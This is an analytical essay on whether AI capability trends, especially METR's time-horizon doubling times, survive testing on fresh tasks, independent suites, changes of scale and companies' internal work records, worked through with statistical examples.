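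Here m is the models' average old score, 55%. The offset is −10 points in both cases, while the slope b is 1 for equal losses and 0.6 for growing ones. For time horizons, the analyst fits the same line to the logarithms of the horizons. If the horizon doubles every D months on the old suite, it doubles every D/b months on the fresh one, so with a slope of 0.6, a doubling time of four months on the old suite would be 6.7 months on the fresh one.

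Estimating the slope b precisely takes many tasks. With 100 independent fresh tasks, each score has a standard error of about five points, which gives b a standard error of about 0.22. A slope of 0.6 is then only 1.8 standard errors below 1. With 400 tasks, b's standard error is half as large. Similar tasks add less precision, because a model that fails one will often fail the others.

Noise in the old scores can also make the trend on the new tasks look slower when it isn't. Suppose the models' true horizons have a standard deviation of one doubling, and the errors in the old scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings. The fitted slope of new scores against old ones will then average 1/(1 + 0.6²), or 0.74, even if both suites measure the same thing. If the true horizons instead have a standard deviation of three doublings, the slope will average 0.96. A safer method is to calculate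 each model's gap between the suites and test whether it grows with release date, since release dates have no measurement error.

A model that sets a record on the old suite probably had some luck there, and the luck won't carry over to new tasks. If researchers rerun only the record-holders, scores will tend to drop on the new tasks even if nobody trained a model on the old ones. It is better to choose models by a rule that ignores their old scores, such as including every major release from certain companies.

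### Making the new tasks equally hard

New tasks can be harder than the old ones by accident. Test builders can reduce this risk by using the same sources, instructions, reviewers and scoring rules as before, and by checking that people do about equally well on both sets.

Models that finished training before the original suite was published are a useful control, because they can't have learned its answers. Suppose these models score eight points lower on the new tasks than on the original ones, and recent models score ten points lower. Then most of the recent models' drop comes from the new tasks being harder, and at most about two points come from training on the original tasks.

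Even that comparison can mislead when the scores are far apart. In the formula that Ho and colleagues use for the capability index, a harder suite has a larger D, which lowers every model's log-odds of success by the same amount if α stays the same. If two models score 80% and 90%, lowering both log-odds by 0.7 reduces their scores to 67% and 82%. The weaker model loses 13 points and the stronger one loses 8, although neither had seen any of the tasks. The gain from the weaker model to the stronger one grows from 10 points to 15. Researchers should therefore compare log-odds when scores are near the ceiling.

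### Rebuilding ImageNet and GSM8k

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for years researchers compared image classifiers on the same test images. Many suspected that classifiers had gradually become fitted to those images. Recht and colleagues' *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested this by closely following the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures.

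Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on new images for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. But the models ranked in almost exactly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to more than one point on the new ones.

If newer classifiers had gained accuracy by overfitting to the old test images, the slope would have been below 1. Recht and colleagues concluded that the classifiers could not generalize even to the slightly harder images in the new test set. The calculation with the 80% and 90% models shows why harder images alone can push the slope above 1. Accuracy on the old test set therefore overstated how reliable the classifiers were, but the newer ones had still improved.

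GSM8k is a suite of grade-school arithmetic word problems that became a standard test for language models. Its problems are public, so they can easily end up in training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems matched to GSM8k's on measures such as how often people solve them and how many steps the solutions take.

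Some models lost as much as 8 points of accuracy on the new problems. In several model families, almost every size and version did worse, so the drop was more than noise in one or two results. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's own problems tended to lose more, which suggests they had seen those problems in training. However, the frontier models showed little or no overfitting, and even the most overfitted models could solve many new problems.

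A trend plotted from record-holders would have held up fairly well in this test, but one plotted from all models would have changed more, by an amount that depends on when the overfitted models came out. GSM1k tested models at only one point in time, so it can't rule out that developers later trained harder on the public problems. A trend that runs for years needs to be tested on new tasks more than once.

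### Suites that keep adding dated tasks

Programming and mathematics contests regularly publish new problems, each with a known date. Several suites collect these problems, so researchers can compare a model's results on problems published before and after its training cutoff.

In 2024, LiveCodeBench, one such suite, found that a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems from the practice site LeetCode released after the model than on earlier ones. In 2025, MathArena, which tests models on recent mathematics competitions, found strong signs that models had already seen problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school contest. The best models still did very well on harder competitions held after their release. As with GSM1k, familiar problems inflated the scores, but much of the ability was real.

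Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff is risky because the contests can get harder or easier. A second model with a different cutoff helps. Suppose model B's training data end six months after model A's. B leads by 15 points on problems from those six months, which only B could have seen, and by nine points on later problems, which are new to both. The six-point difference is a rough estimate of what B gained from exposure, provided that the two sets of problems suit the models about equally well.

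Measuring a growth rate this way is harder still, because a suite that replaces its problems has no fixed scale. If the best score is 60% on both last year's problems and this year's, ability may not have changed, or it may have risen while the contests got harder. Researchers can only tell by running some older models on each new batch, which becomes impossible once a company withdraws those models.

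### METR expands its suite

METR's time-horizon suite is a longer-running case, although METR has mostly added to the old tasks rather than replaced them. The January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. Tasks that take people eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. (Cotra's count of 19 covers only software engineering tasks of more than eight hours.)

Nearly all the growth was in HCAST. By METR's count, the new version has 157 HCAST tasks, up from 97, and five RE-Bench tasks, down from seven. It keeps the 66 very short tasks. At least 38% of the HCAST tasks are therefore new, and the share is higher if METR also replaced some flawed ones.

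The commentary *METR Time Horizons* contrasts METR's old doubling time of seven months with a new pace of ten times a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. This comparison overstates the effect of the new tasks, because the seven-month figure covered models back to 2019, whereas the faster pace is for recent ones. METR's original paper had already hinted at such a pace for 2024. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, who cited the revision, shortened their estimates by only a month or a month and a half. Even if the revision caused all of that change, its effect was far smaller than the drop from seven months to 3.6.

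If training on the old tasks had inflated the newest models' horizons, adding new tasks should have slowed the trend. It got faster, which is some evidence against that explanation. The evidence is limited because METR wanted longer tasks rather than ones that matched the old tasks, and because the old tasks are still part of every estimate. METR publishes its raw data, so someone could run a cleaner test by fitting every model twice, once on the tasks that carried over and once on the added ones, and comparing the two doubling times.

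Removing a few broken short tasks could also lower the headline horizon of the strongest models while barely affecting older ones. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. With no failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop much more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

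### Opus 4.6 without the public tasks

METR has published the instructions and solutions for about 15% of its tasks: one of the 66 very short ones, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. Each listing includes a request that developers not train on them. In March 2026 METR recalculated the horizons using only private tasks.

Most 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, some up and some down. With a four-month doubling time, a 10% change equals about 17 days of progress, so it hardly matters. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

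How much the 40% drop changes a growth rate depends on how many other models are in the fit. The drop equals 0.74 doublings. Suppose models are released at even intervals, each one doubling above the last, and the newest falls by that much. With five models, a four-month doubling time becomes 4.7 months. With 15, it becomes only 4.1 months. The result is therefore a serious problem for anyone who argues from a handful of models that growth has recently accelerated, but not for the long-run trend.

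The difference is even larger for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. The published figures imply a doubling time of two months. If Opus 4.5's horizon is about the same on private tasks, the private figure for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of 4.8 months.

Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. The table lists the public tasks that Opus 4.5 didn't solve every time.

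| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Local research (HCAST) | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression (HCAST) | 0% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning for a small chat model (RE-Bench) | 0% | 100% |
| Running a model on Rust programming contests (RE-Bench) | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling law (RE-Bench) | 25% | 86% |
| Fixing an embedding (RE-Bench) | 50% | 100% |

This looks a lot like the result of a model having seen the answers, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. A reasonable alternative is that Opus 4.6 did well on RE-Bench because its tasks require improving a measurable result as far as possible, which the model is unusually good at on other tasks too. METR's analyst suspected that the drop mainly showed how much a few tasks can affect one model's horizon.

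The test can't separate these explanations because METR had published every RE-Bench task, so removing the public tasks also removed a whole type of work. METR could settle the matter by writing a few new optimization problems in the style of RE-Bench, each taking about eight hours, and keeping them private. If Opus 4.6 did as well on those, its 12-hour figure would be much more credible. The alternative explanation seems more likely for now, given how well the model does on similar work, but a company's assurance about its own training data can't replace testing the model on new private problems.

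The 80% horizons changed more than the 50% horizons when METR removed the public tasks, and many recent models did somewhat worse. This resembles the case of growing losses, in which the fresh tasks undermine the growth rate. METR doesn't attribute the change to any one model, so the 80% trend may be more vulnerable than the 50% trend to whatever is special about the public tasks.

### Predicting task families left out of the fit

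METR can also simulate a test on new tasks using the tasks it already has. These belong to about 80 families, each with one to 20 similar tasks. METR removed one family at a time, fitted a model's success curve to the others, and used the curve to predict how that model would do on the missing family. Removing single tasks would have made the test too easy, since a model's result on one task often predicts its result on a near-copy.

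As in Nguyen and Fithian's comparison, a slope shared by all models predicted better than METR's separate slopes. Several other curves predicted about as well as METR's but can give quite different horizons for the same model. For Opus 4.6, the horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%.

Most of the reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%. Older models' horizons change less, so the choice affects the growth rate as well as the horizons themselves. A 35% reduction in the newest model's horizon is 0.62 doublings, nearly as large as the effect of removing the public tasks.

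METR uses a related idea to calculate its confidence intervals. For each model, it repeatedly draws a random selection of task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the horizon each time. This approximates how the horizon would vary if METR rebuilt the suite the same way but wrote different tasks. For recent models, the horizon often changes by a factor of two in either direction. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice of curve.

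That doesn't make the growth rate equally uncertain. If a new suite happened to be harder, it would lower many models' horizons at once, and a shift they all share doesn't affect the doubling time. But old and new models' horizons depend on different parts of the suite, so an unlucky choice of ten-hour tasks can change Opus 4.6's horizon considerably without affecting GPT-4's, which changes the trend.

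Both methods are limited to the tasks METR already has. If every family over-represents work that is easy for AI, curves fitted to some families will still predict the others well, and every random selection will have the same bias.

### A second suite, and one trend across both

The first suite had no tasks over 30 hours, and by spring 2026 it could no longer measure the strongest models reliably. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which comes from combining that suite with the longer, more open-ended one that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November.

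The trend has therefore not collapsed on new tasks. This is a success, because if progress on the first suite had come mostly from skills particular to it, the strongest models should have stalled on the second. But a rate fitted across both suites is weaker evidence than the same rate found on each separately, because the fitted rate depends on how well the two suites' scales match.

Suppose the true doubling time is four months, and the first suite supplies one year of data and the second suite the next. If horizons on the second suite are all 50% too long, the jump between suites steepens the whole trend, and the fitted doubling time for evenly spaced models is 3.5 months. If those horizons are all a third too short, it is about 4.7 months. A mismatch of this size could account for much of the gap between the AI Futures Project's four to four and a half months and the new figure of 3.6.

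To rule that out, METR would need several models, from weak to strong, with reliable results on both suites. It could use them to estimate the offset between the two scales and, with enough models, the slope as well. Models that score almost nothing on the second suite or almost everything on the first are of little use for this.

Human times are the most likely cause of a mismatch. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the first suite had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes that the longest tasks, which matter most, more often have guessed times. In the second suite, most times are estimates. Random errors in these estimates partly cancel out over many tasks, but if experts consistently overestimate how long a week-long project takes, every strong model's horizon will be too long.

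Measuring the times properly would take a lot of skilled work. METR typically had about four people attempt each task in the first suite. For 30 tasks of 40 hours each, four attempts per task would take 4,800 hours if every attempt succeeded, or nearly two and a half years of full-time work by one skilled professional.

Even perfect human times wouldn't guarantee that two suites were equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian's best model treats a task's difficulty as the sum of a part that depends on human time, a part shared by its family and a part of its own:

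difficulty = f(log time) + family effect + task effect

Two sets of five-hour tasks can therefore have the same human times but different family effects. If families typically differ by as much as a factor of two in horizon, the average over ten families is still uncertain by a factor of about 1.25. On tasks between two and 30 minutes, where f is nearly flat, matching human times more precisely hardly helps. It would be better to match the suites on both human time and how often a few older models succeed.

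### Work that a computer can't check

New tasks by the same builders tend to share the old tasks' limitations. METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check automatically, and describes them as much "cleaner" than real work. Developers can train models on this kind of problem because the automatic check also supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. More tasks of the same kind would show whether models had memorized the old ones, but not whether they had become better at checkable work than at other work.

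There is fairly good evidence that AI models do worse on other work. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model exceeded 30% on the messier half of METR's original tasks. Those models are old now, but in Hong's tests at Epoch AI, none of six leading models met the standard for an employee, which suggests that the gap has not closed.

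Whether the trend is slower on such work is a separate question. In METR's original paper, models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This fits the case of equal losses, but it is only modest support because even the messier tasks were scored automatically and the sample was small.

Well-specified projects can also be easier for agents than their length suggests. Cotra points to agents that wrote a browser or a C compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than expected from the agents' measured horizons. A new suite full of such projects would raise the measured horizon, and one full of messy work would lower it, even if the builders got every human time right.

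METR's November tests included some work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

These results can't yet give a growth rate. If no model designs a useful evaluation, older and newer models all score zero, even if the newer ones came much closer. A finer scale would help, such as the hours of work each proposal saves a researcher or how often staff prefer it to a human colleague's. METR would then have to keep the judges and their standards the same for several generations of models, because staff who use AI every day may gradually expect more from it.

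## Comparing trends across independently built test suites

METR built both of its suites, so a habit of its task-writers could affect the trend on each. Suites built by other groups are less likely to share that habit. Similarly, the annotators' low time estimates for easy tasks probably made the trend on SWE-bench Verified too steep, but a team that times people on mathematics problems has no particular reason to make the same mistake. If horizons grow in much the same way on suites with different authors, tasks and scoring rules, a flaw in one suite can't explain the shared trend.

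Agreement is no help against an artifact that all the suites share, and they have a lot in common:

- They test the same models, so an unusually good one raises every curve at once.
- They cover similar fields. Many test programming or mathematics, which developers also train for.
- They run new models in new scaffolds. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, point out that this makes the two kinds of improvement very hard to separate on tests of AI agents.
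- They prefer answers that a computer can check.
- They contain tasks that are slightly too hard for current models. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledges that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years.

Independently built test suites can show similar progress because their builders chose tasks in similar ways. Such suites tend to show low scores at first and large gains soon after, and they all under-represent work that AI will find hard for many years.

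### How much nine suites are worth

The formula for the effective number of forecasts, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), also applies to suites, with r as the correlation between the errors in any two suites' growth rates. It holds because, if each error has variance s², the average of n estimates has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n, compared with s²/n for independent ones. Nine suites with a correlation of 0.7 count as about 1.4 independent ones. A tenth suite like the first nine would add less than 0.01 to the effective number, but a suite with independent errors would add 1. One test in a neglected field can therefore add more information than dozens of further programming tests.

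The correlation in the formula is between the suites' errors rather than their scores. Scores can be highly correlated because all the suites measure the same real ability. Nobody knows the true errors, so 0.7 is only an illustration. If r were 0.3, nine suites would count as 2.6 independent ones.

The same reasoning applies to agreement between whole forecasting methods. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI. They think this consistency strengthens the signal, but add that all the methods share significant limitations. Survey respondents and traders can also look at the same capability charts, so their forecasts are unlikely to be independent of them.

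### Time horizons in other fields

In July 2025, METR applied its method to nine benchmarks from several fields. Doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, with a median of about four months. METR describes the trends as similarly exponential but with very different absolute horizons.

The doubling times imply very different rates of yearly growth. Doubling every 2.5 months is 28-fold growth in a year, every four months is eightfold, and every 17 months is only 1.6-fold. The study is good evidence that growth isn't peculiar to METR's tasks, but it doesn't show that AI improves at the same rate everywhere.

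Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR attributes this gap partly to models' poor perception. The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI* gives figures consistent with a gap of that size. People succeeded on about 73% of OSWorld's computer tasks and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems of the time scored a little over 40%. OpenAI's o3 had a software horizon of 92 minutes, about 49 times the median human time on OSWorld.

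A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If time horizons in both fields double every four months, computer use is about two years behind software, so a forecast based on the software trend would predict computer-use abilities about two years too early. The gap can be larger for physical work. METR's note estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

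A time horizon has no clear meaning on some suites. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices, which should be a decent guide to how long each job takes. But according to METR's note, OpenAI found that price did not correlate with whether a model succeeded, and the note does not explain why.

METR's formula shows what goes wrong. If a model succeeds on a share p of tasks around length t, then

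ln h = ln t + ln(p/(1 − p)) / β

When task length predicts success well, β is about 1, and a rise in p from 45% to 55% makes the horizon 1.5 times as long. When length hardly matters and β is 0.05, the same rise makes the horizon about 3,000 times as long. The resulting doubling time would be extremely short and meaningless. Leaving such suites out of a comparison is reasonable, but the remaining suites then agree partly because the method works on them.

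### Checking the time horizon against 38 benchmarks

Instead of calculating a horizon for every suite, Ho and colleagues checked whether their capability index predicts METR's horizons. They fitted a straight line between the index and the logarithm of the horizon on a random 60% of the models in METR's data, then tested it on the other 40%. The R-squared was 0.85, and the formula was

h = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

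with h in minutes. The table compares its predictions with METR's measurements for four models from 2025.

| Model | Index value C | Predicted horizon | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 92 min |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 min | 110 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 137 min |

These are reasonable predictions from a single number, and the index did better than most individual suites. Only 18 of the 38 suites shared enough models with METR's data to be tested, and their median R-squared was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R-squared, meaning it predicted horizons worse than guessing the average. This is surprising because METR's suite also tests software work. One possible reason is that many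 of the scores Ho and colleagues collected from outside sources come from different scaffolds.

An R-squared of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both measures rise over time. Suppose release date accounts for 92% of the variation in each measure, and the remaining variation in one is unrelated to that in the other. Their correlation is then 0.92, and the R-squared is 0.92², or 0.85. Two measures can agree this well even if they have nothing in common except growth. A better test would be whether models ahead of the trend on one measure are also ahead on the other.

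The two measures agree much less about short-term rates. Over the 164 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, the index implies 2.3 doublings of the horizon, or one every 72 days, while METR measured 1.2, or one every 135 days. Two models are a poor basis for a rate, but arguments about a recent acceleration often use periods this short.

Over a longer period, the best models gained 0.55 index units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. By the formula above, that is a doubling time of about four months (3.4 to 5 months across the interval). This matches the median of METR's nine benchmarks, but it isn't fully independent confirmation, because Ho and colleagues used METR's horizons to convert index units into time.

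The index can also help detect training aimed at the benchmarks that companies advertise. The analyst divides the suites into those that companies quote when they launch models and those they don't, then estimates each model's capability from each group. If the models gain 0.65 units a year on the advertised suites and 0.45 on the others, the difference is 0.20. Any two groups of suites will differ somewhat, so the analyst also divides the suites at random, perhaps a thousand times, and counts how often the difference is at least that large. If this happens in 300 of the random divisions, the original difference could easily be due to chance, but if it happens in only ten, the advertised suites probably do differ from the rest.

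Fitting the two groups separately would spoil this partition test by putting them in different units, because doubling every slope α and halving every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The analyst can avoid this by keeping the slopes and difficulties from the full fit and re-estimating only the capabilities. Even then, the test can't detect developers' general preference for programming and mathematics, which would raise scores in both groups.

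### A change of scale can bend or straighten any curve

Ho and colleagues' index rises in a fairly straight line, while METR's horizon rises exponentially. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that these are essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

Measuring a rate of progress requires an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount. On the Celsius scale, for example, going from 20 to 30 degrees is the same increase as going from 100 to 110. Exam marks lack this property, so a student who scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better at it than one who scores 4, but not 50% better. Lewis argues that AI benchmarks have the same limitation, because a small increase in score could reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse.

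The table shows one series of horizons on three scales. All three put the models in the same order.

| Months | Horizon in hours | Doublings | −1/horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | −0.25 |
| 12 | 8 | 3 | −0.125 |

Progress accelerates on the first scale, is steady on the second and slows towards zero on the third. Any series that keeps rising even becomes a perfectly straight line if each value is replaced with the date on which AI reached it. So a straight line on some scale is evidence of steady progress only if there is an independent reason to use that scale.

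The index's scale depends on assuming that scores follow a logistic curve. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well (an R-squared of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the logistic curve). On METR's suite, the horizon roughly doubles with each additional six percentage points of tasks solved, so steady gains in score become exponential gains in hours.

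Lewis thinks the logarithmic axis is closer to what people mean by ability. People's completion times also tend to vary by multiples, and a hard problem can take a novice hundreds of times as long as an expert. Treating hours as units of capability leads to odd conclusions. In Lewis's data, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes, so the 426-minute step between them would count as a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

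### What survives a change of scale

The models keep the same order on every scale in question, because each scale puts a better model above a worse one. The date on which a model first passes another model's level also stays the same.

A smooth change of scale also preserves a sudden break in the trend. Suppose capability y rises at rate a before a certain date and at rate b after it. On a new scale g(y), the rates just before and just after the break are g′(y)a and g′(y)b. The factor g′(y) is the same in both, so the date of the break and the ratio b/a don't change. A smooth change of scale therefore can't create or remove a sudden doubling of speed, but it can create or hide a gradual acceleration over several years.

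Lewis's most important objection is that the scale may have a sharp bend. METR's suite joins very short tasks to the longer ones in HCAST. If a long task consists of many short steps, a small improvement on each step greatly raises success on the whole task. With 50 steps, raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99% raises success on the full task from 36% to 61%. Steady improvement would then look faster once models had mastered the short tasks and begun to succeed on the long ones. Lewis finds that METR's trend gets steeper when models solve about a quarter of the suite, which is where the very short tasks end.

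The Epoch index may have a similar bend. Many new suites for mathematics, programming and reasoning appeared in 2024, as companies began to release reasoning models. Lewis found that suites from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The 2024 acceleration in both measures could therefore come from the same change in testing. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the index might still measure models' capability correctly even if newer suites separate them more sharply.

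Comparing companies partly tests whether the bend occurs at a fixed score. If it did, every company's line would get steeper when its models reached that score, whatever the date. But in nostalgebraist's account of the Epoch index, OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, long after its models had passed the scores at which OpenAI's line bent. That counts against a bend at a fixed score, though the comparison depends on few models. It doesn't rule out Lewis's other suggestion, that the newer suites favour reasoning models in particular.

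The best reply to the scale argument is that hours of human work have a practical meaning. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so it matters whether AI can do a job that would take a person a month. A forecast that models will reach 167-hour tasks by 2030 can turn out true or false even if no one agrees on a unit of intelligence. Lewis accepts that this helps a little, but answers that doubling the horizon needn't double the economic value. METR agrees that it doesn't double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures may take people longer to fix.

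The reply works for claims about task length, such as the claim that the horizon on a certain kind of task doubles every four months. But the scale argument still undermines the further claim that AI is therefore becoming twice as capable every four months, and adding more suites wouldn't change that.

### Are recent gains concentrated on hard tasks?

Meng and colleagues examine another pattern that can appear on many suites. Recent models have gained most on hard tasks, whereas earlier ones gained most on easy tasks. This can happen without any change in the nature of progress, so it isn't enough to show that AI has acquired a new kind of ability.

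The Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing, offers a simpler explanation:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The table shows an easy task (b = 0) and a hard one (b = 4) as ability rises in steps of two units.

| Ability | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

The first rise in ability adds 38 points on the easy task and 10 on the hard one, while the second adds 10 on the easy task and 38 on the hard one. The gains shift to the hard task only because the easy one is near its ceiling. Meng and colleagues found that a single rising ability reproduces most of the shift in METR's data. The same shift would appear on any suite scored from 0% to 100%, so finding it on ten suites would hardly be more informative than finding it on one.

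To look for a real change of shape, the researchers used LiveCodeBench, which runs models without a scaffold and takes its easy, medium and hard labels from human contests. Their data cover 66 models and 1,055 problems. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, held it fixed, and then fitted the results on hard problems:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = αθ + c + δ × post

The constant c accounts for each problem's difficulty, and post is 1 for models released since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and 0 for earlier ones. If δ is above zero, newer models do better on hard problems than their other results predict. The estimate of δ was 0.40, enough to raise the success rate on hard problems from about 18% to 25%.

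That estimate sets α to 1, which assumes that hard problems separate models no more sharply than the others do. Meng and colleagues call this assumption conservative, but a larger α would attribute more of the gain to general ability and less to δ. If the newer models are two units more able on average, an α of 1.2 would remove the effect. Lewis's suspicion that harder tests separate models more sharply is therefore a serious problem for this result. Meng and colleagues could not estimate α and δ together, because the two trade off almost perfectly in their data.

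Meng and colleagues limit their conclusion to competitive programming. The effect comes mostly from the strongest reasoning models and appears on hard problems that need only short reasoning, so it isn't evidence about week-long projects. The finding that one rising ability explains most of the pattern is better supported, and it means that a single number such as the index loses less information than the changing pattern of gains might suggest.

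### Benchmarks compared with work inside AI companies

The sharpest disagreement is between benchmark horizons and companies' records of their own work. At 80% success, the horizons Naam converts from the Epoch index are 33 times the internal horizons for OpenAI's own models and 41 times those for Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam's conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

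OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares of research tasks that agents completed without human help, for two ranges of human effort. Fitting METR's formula through the middle of each range gives the horizons in the lower half of the table.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
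|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies, so the low internal horizon seems about right. The October figure is a long extrapolation, though, since neither range includes tasks shorter than two hours. If success on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the figure would have been 24 minutes.

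Google's internal evidence points in the same direction. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of it. This finding concerns the speed of research, so it doesn't confirm a particular horizon or the factor of 41.

Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than benchmark trends predict. The table supports this at 80% success, where horizons grew only about 30% in seven months. At 50% success, the same data give a doubling time of about five months, close to the four-month median of METR's nine benchmarks. The two results differ because the fitted success curve became flatter. METR warns that better results on hard tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. The slow growth at 80% may therefore be partly an artifact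 of the fit.

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. The conversion adds uncertainty, and 26.7 hours is beyond the range METR's suite could measure reliably. METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 15 times OpenAI's implied 12 minutes and 21 times Google's nine. This gap is smaller and is between different companies' models, but it avoids the conversion and is still large.

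Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, which could explain part of the gap between the best model anywhere and OpenAI's internal results. It can't explain the factors of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's work with that company's own models.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible as set, the October horizon at 80% success on the remaining tasks would be 44 minutes instead of 16, and the factor of 33 would fall to about 12.

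OpenAI's data also depend on which jobs researchers give to agents and how they count the results. According to The Rundown AI, the success charts in the company's September report leave out uncertain outcomes, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. Agents working with people therefore succeeded on such tasks more than twice as often as agents working alone. A time horizon measured without human help understates how useful the agents are, but it is the right figure for judging whether they can replace the researcher.

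The largest correction may come from whose working hours are counted. METR advises reading its two-hour tasks as two hours of work for someone new to the project. According to Lewis, METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors on tasks from METR's code. OpenAI's estimates of human effort may assume researchers who know the project equally well. If so, that difference alone could reduce the factor of 33 to about three. With a fifth of the tasks impossible as well, it would be close to one.

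## Simulating an irregular process to see whether it looks smooth

Agreement between suites can show that a trend isn't peculiar to one set of tasks, but not how regular the underlying progress was. To test that, researchers can simulate irregular histories of progress, measure and plot them the same way as the real models, and compare the results. If irregular histories routinely produce plots as smooth as METR's, the smoothness isn't evidence of steady progress.

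### The procedure

1. Write down a null process, the rule that generates these histories of AI ability.
2. Place model releases on that history, at the real release dates if possible.
3. Simulate the testing of each model, including measurement error.
4. Apply the rule that decides which results go on the plot, such as keeping only record-breakers.
5. Run the real analysis on what remains, and compute summary statistics chosen beforehand, such as R-squared.
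6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 thousands of times with new random numbers, and see where the real value falls among the simulated ones.

The simplest irregular history has jumps at random times. *Approximate Bayesian computation for stochastic hybrid systems with empirically observed ergodic behaviour* (2025) gives a standard way to generate these jumps. The program draws a waiting time from an exponential distribution, moves forward by that time, makes a jump, and repeats until it passes the end of the period. If the jump rate changes over time, the program draws candidate jumps at the highest possible rate and accepts each with probability equal to the rate at that moment divided by the highest rate.

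For step 3, it is better to simulate the individual attempts than to add a random error to each model's horizon. All models face the same tasks, so an unusually easy task raises several horizons at once. Repeated attempts by one model at the same task also provide less information than the same number of independent attempts. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this by giving each pair of model and task its own success rate, drawn at random around the rate expected from the model's ability and the task's difficulty.

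The comparison in step 6 usually ends in a p-value. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), which compares simulated behaviour with real behaviour, uses this version:

p = (1/B) Σ 1[ |M_b − μ| ≥ |M_obs − μ| ]

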